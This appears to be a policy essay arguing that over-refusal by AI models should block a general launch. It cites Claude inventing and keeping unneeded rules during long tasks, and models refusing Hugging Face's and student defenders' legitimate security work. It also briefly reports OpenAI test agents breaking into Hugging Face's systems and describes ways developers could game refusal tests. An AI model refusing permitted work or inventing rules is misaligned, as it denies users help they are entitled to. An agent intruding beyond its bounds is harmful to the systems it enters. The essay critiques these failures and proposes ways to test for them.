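Other fixes have no date. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that in late November Anthropic acknowledged "excess caution" in Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. During a long task, Claude may invent extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at Anthropic, said the company was working on a correction but didn't say when it would arrive. Until then, users can ask Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones. Users who don't know about the problem won't think to do this, because Claude never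 openly refuses.

Developers can also fix some harmful outputs after launch, not only refusals. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, and it could respond the same way to many kinds of ordinary harmful output. The important question is how much damage an error does before the developer fixes it. If a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, neither over-refusal nor harmful output is easy to correct, because people keep using the old copies.

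### Users who can't go elsewhere

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions, which meant giving a model large amounts of real attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the model providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

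After being refused, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models, and it advised other defenders to have a model of their own ready before an attack.

Most security teams can't switch models at short notice, according to *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for the security company Cisco Talos. Hugging Face could switch because its business is hosting open models. An ordinary security team depends on whichever commercial model its employer has bought, and if that model refuses during an attack, the analyst has to do the work by hand. Bianco advises organisations to track how often their models refuse. A hospital patient or a call-centre worker has even less choice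 of model.

The argument that users can go elsewhere is also hard to combine with the case for strict filters on the same kind of request. If a refused user can get equally good help from another model, so can an attacker, and the filter prevents little harm. If no other model is as good, the filter may prevent a lot of harm, but the refused user loses something valuable.

### Scale's study of student defenders

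The most detailed study of AI models refusing to help cyber defenders is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Scale. It analysed 2,390 single-message requests from defenders in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional hackers. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A program searched the replies for stock phrases and counted three kinds as refusals: flat denials, denials with an explanation or deflection, and generic guidance without usable detail.

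By this count the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates varied even more by task.

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students explained that they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the blue team (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of requests without such an explanation. When the researchers rewrote the requests without these explanations, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Attackers often claim to have permission, so the models may have learned to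 associate the claim with attacks.

The models seem to have refused requests because the requests as a whole resembled harmful ones, not just because they contained forbidden words. The researchers trained a program to predict refusals from a numerical summary of each request's meaning, and it scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only the suspicious words and the claims of permission scored 0.57.

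The study has several weaknesses. All three models date from 2024, so its rates are weak evidence about current models. The researchers don't give the number of requests for each task, so 43.8% could mean 70 refusals out of 160 or 7 out of 16. In the second case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%. They also sorted requests by keyword and used the first match on their list, so a request to harden a server against malware would have counted as malware analysis. The highest rate, 50% for requests with both a suspicious word and a claim of permission, seems to be based on only about ten requests, judging by the other published percentages.

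The phrase search was also unreliable. Three of the researchers read a sample of 200 replies and judged 35% of them to be refusals, whereas the program had flagged 50%. The study's agreement figures imply that the readers rejected 35 of the 100 flagged replies and found 5 refusals among the 100 that the program had passed. Across the whole study, the same error rates would mean about 102 false alarms and 105 missed refusals, which nearly cancel out. The overall rate of 12.2% may therefore be about right, even though roughly a third of the flagged replies weren't refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, but that doesn't follow for the overall rate. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, describes the 12.2% as "outright refusal", but the paper's count includes the vaguer kinds of refusal too.

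Some of the refusals may also have been justified. One student asked Llama for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student had permission, but an attacker could have sent the same message. The researchers planned to compare each student team's refusal rate with its score in the competition, but published no result. The study is good evidence that models deny help to real defenders, but not that the defenders lost because of it.

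### What a delay would cost

The most serious objection to a blocking rule is that it could leave users with less help than launching the flawed model would. Suppose an answer from the current model is worth 100 points to a user, an answer from the new model is worth 110, and no answer is worth nothing. The current model refuses 1% of harmless requests, so it averages 99 points. The new model averages more than that as long as it refuses fewer than 10%:

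110 × (1 − 0.10) = 99

If users can easily go back to the current model when the new one refuses, the new one is an improvement at almost any refusal rate. A developer that enforced a 0.5% limit would then withhold a better model from everyone because of a fault most would never notice.

But the average doesn't show how unevenly the loss is spread. If the developer has withdrawn the old model, or a biologist's software uses only the new one, a biologist whose requests the new model refuses 90% of the time gets 11 points instead of 99. The objection also depends on a failing candidate being already finished and waiting. If the limit has been in force for months, the team will usually have trained the model and its filters to meet it, though this doesn't always work. Anthropic might not have had a precise biology classifier by June however early it had set a limit, and under a strict rule programmers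 and lawyers would then have gone several weeks without Fable 5.

A developer can limit the launch to the domains the model passed, keep the old model as the default for the others, and tell buyers which work the new one won't do. It can also let vetted users past the filters. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards, and Anthropic set up a biology access programme for Fable 5.1 with the US government. After the attack on Hugging Face, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird argued for this kind of solution in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails*, a Reuters story from July 2026, saying he wanted the labs to "rethink the architecture of access rather than abandon safety".

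Restricted access can also come too late. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme only after the attack, when the most urgent work was over. A label helps the person who chooses the model, but often doesn't help the employee who has to use it.

Over-refusal should block a general launch by default. The developer should normally respond to a failure by restricting the release, but should hold back the model entirely if the failure affects most domains, if the model will replace an old one that users still need, or if people will download it and the developer can't correct it later. If no version of the model passes both the refusal test and the harm test, the developer should waive the refusal limit before the harm limit.

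### Writing the rule

A usable rule has to settle eight things.

1. The requests. The developer divides harmless requests into domains that match people's work, such as virology, nursing and network defence. Practitioners write them, and two independent experts must agree that the model should answer each one whoever is asking. Difficulty matters a great deal. When Jordan tested six models, they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe questions in XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set. A limit of 0.5% would be within reach on the first and hopeless on the second.

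2. The definition of a refusal. The count includes every harmless request that doesn't get a useful answer from the new model itself. That covers refusals by the model, blocks by a classifier, fallbacks to a weaker model, empty replies and replies without substance. In Jordan's tests, a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5 on 794 prompts and the model itself refused 790, so counting only the model's own words would have missed half. Empty replies are easy to lose as well. *SteerBench-Work* left three cases out of its over-refusal rate because Anthropic models had returned no readable decision in any of five attempts. For a launch rule, those are failures.

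3. The judges. Other models read the replies, and people check a sample. Searching for stock phrases doesn't work, and its errors go in both directions. For GPT-5 mini, Jordan found that a phrase search gave a refusal rate of 32.8% when the judges' figure was 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. For Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%.

4. The product. The developer tests each version that people will use, with its launch filters and default settings. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website and in none through the API. Refusing may have been right in that case, but a test run only through the API would equally miss wrongful refusals on the website.

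5. The limit. The developer writes it down, with the version of the test, before anyone runs the candidate. Researchers already do something similar when they compare training methods. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which edits a model so that it refuses selected kinds of request, treats any method that refuses more than 10% of benign prompts as unfit to deploy, however many harmful prompts it refuses.

6. The comparison. The current model answers the same requests, and the candidate must not be clearly worse, even if it meets the limit.

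7. The harm test. The developer runs its harmful requests on the same version of the product. Scale Labs built its FORTRESS benchmark to measure both errors because many tests of over-refusal are separate from tests of a model's resistance to misuse. If the developer loosens a filter to pass one half, it has to repeat both.

8. The waiver. A named person outside the product team may waive the limit, in writing, for a fixed period. On launch day the developer publishes the failed result, the domains affected, the reason for the waiver and the date it expires. The expiry date turns a promise to fix refusals later into something users can hold the company to.

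### How many requests to test

Suppose the limit is 0.5%. A candidate that refuses 0.3% of the test requests seems to pass, but a small test can give a low figure by luck. The rule should therefore apply to a one-sided 95% upper bound. This is the highest true refusal rate that would still produce so few refusals at least 5% of the time. For k refusals among n requests, it is the value of p at which:

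P(k or fewer refusals in n requests, if the true rate is p) = 0.05

| Requests | Refusals | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result at a 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 0.30% | 0.59% | Fails |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.20% | 0.46% | Passes |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.30% | 0.41% | Passes |
| 10,000 | 39 | 0.39% | 0.51% | Fails |

Six refusals in 2,000 requests and 30 in 10,000 are both an observed rate of 0.3%, but only the larger test gives strong enough evidence that the true rate is below the limit. With fewer than 598 requests, a candidate would fail even if it refused none of them. A candidate whose true rate is 0.3% would pass the smaller test only about 28% of the time and the larger one about 93%, so a developer with a good model has a reason to test thoroughly.

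The opposite rule, failing a candidate only if the test proved its rate was above 0.5%, would make small tests easier to pass. With 100 requests, a candidate could refuse two and still pass, because two refusals in 100 aren't convincing evidence of a rate above 0.5%. Very small sets prove little in either direction. For example, *RISA* (2026), a method for correcting a model's mistaken refusals, made the right correction in 6 of 20 cases on one set, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from 15% to 52%.

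The calculation assumes that the requests are independent. Suppose the 10,000 requests are 2,000 questions, each worded five ways, and the model refuses all five wordings or none. The 30 refusals then come from six questions, and the candidate has the same 0.59% upper bound as in the smaller test, so it should fail.

The comparison with the current model needs fewer requests because both models answer the same ones. Suppose that, out of 10,000 requests, both models refuse 12, only the current model refuses 8, and only the candidate refuses 24. The candidate refuses 36 in total, which is within the 0.5% limit but more than the current model's 20. If the two models were equally likely to refuse, each of the 32 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the candidate would be the one refusing in 24 or more of them about 0.35% of the time. The rule could be to send back any candidate for which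 that chance is below 5%.

### A blocked domain behind a good average

Those 36 refusals could all come from one small field. Suppose only 40 of the 10,000 requests are about virology, and the candidate refuses 36 of them. It would then refuse 90% of virology requests but still pass, because its overall refusal rate is 0.36%, with an upper bound of 0.48%.

Each domain therefore needs its own limit and enough requests to test it. With ten domains of 1,000 requests each, the developer could keep the overall limit at 0.5% and allow up to 2% in any one domain. By the same upper-bound method, a candidate could refuse at most 12 of the 1,000 requests in a domain to pass.

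Testing many domains also creates more chances to fail by bad luck. A candidate with a true rate of 1% in every domain would pass any one test about 79% of the time, but all ten only about 10% of the time. A candidate with a true rate of 0.5% would pass all ten about 98% of the time. This is a reason to set domain limits well above the rate the developer expects. It is also a reason to let the developer retest a narrowly failed domain once, with a larger set of new requests, if the rule provides for that in advance.

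The domains have to be narrow enough that improvement in one area doesn't hide over-refusal in another. A single "biology and medicine" domain could have looked much better after Anthropic's August update to Fable 5, even though the filters still blocked professional researchers.

### Passing without improving

The easiest way to cheat is to add easy requests. Suppose a candidate refuses 60 of 2,000 difficult requests, or 3%. If the developer adds 18,000 simple questions about cooking and spelling and the candidate answers them all, its refusal rate falls to 0.3%, with an upper bound of 0.37%, and it passes. The rule should therefore fix the share of difficult requests in each domain as well as the total.

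A developer could also repeat the test until it got a lucky result. A candidate exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing each time, so with ten fresh sets of requests it could have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Publishing every attempt would expose this, and requiring the developer to change the candidate before retesting it would help prevent it.

After seeing the results, a developer could also get around the rule by reclassifying refused requests as "dual-use" or as part of the classifier's safety margin, and then removing them. The experts' labels should be final before the test, and the developer should publish how many requests it later removes and why. Training the model on the test requests is harder to detect, so an outside organisation should keep them secret.

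Data retention has been an obstacle to that arrangement. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside evaluators withheld their private prompts from Fable 5 because Anthropic retained data for 30 days. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting eligible customers use the model without this retention, and an independent tester would need the same terms.

No wording will stop a company set on evading the rule. thezvi argued in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (October 2026) that a developer can't have "rules that cannot be gamed by those determined to game them", and that rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture. Publishing results by domain would at least let outsiders check them against their own tests. If a developer reported a refusal rate of 0.4% for chemistry and a university's chemists found that the model refused 10% of their harmless questions, the developer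 would have to explain the difference.
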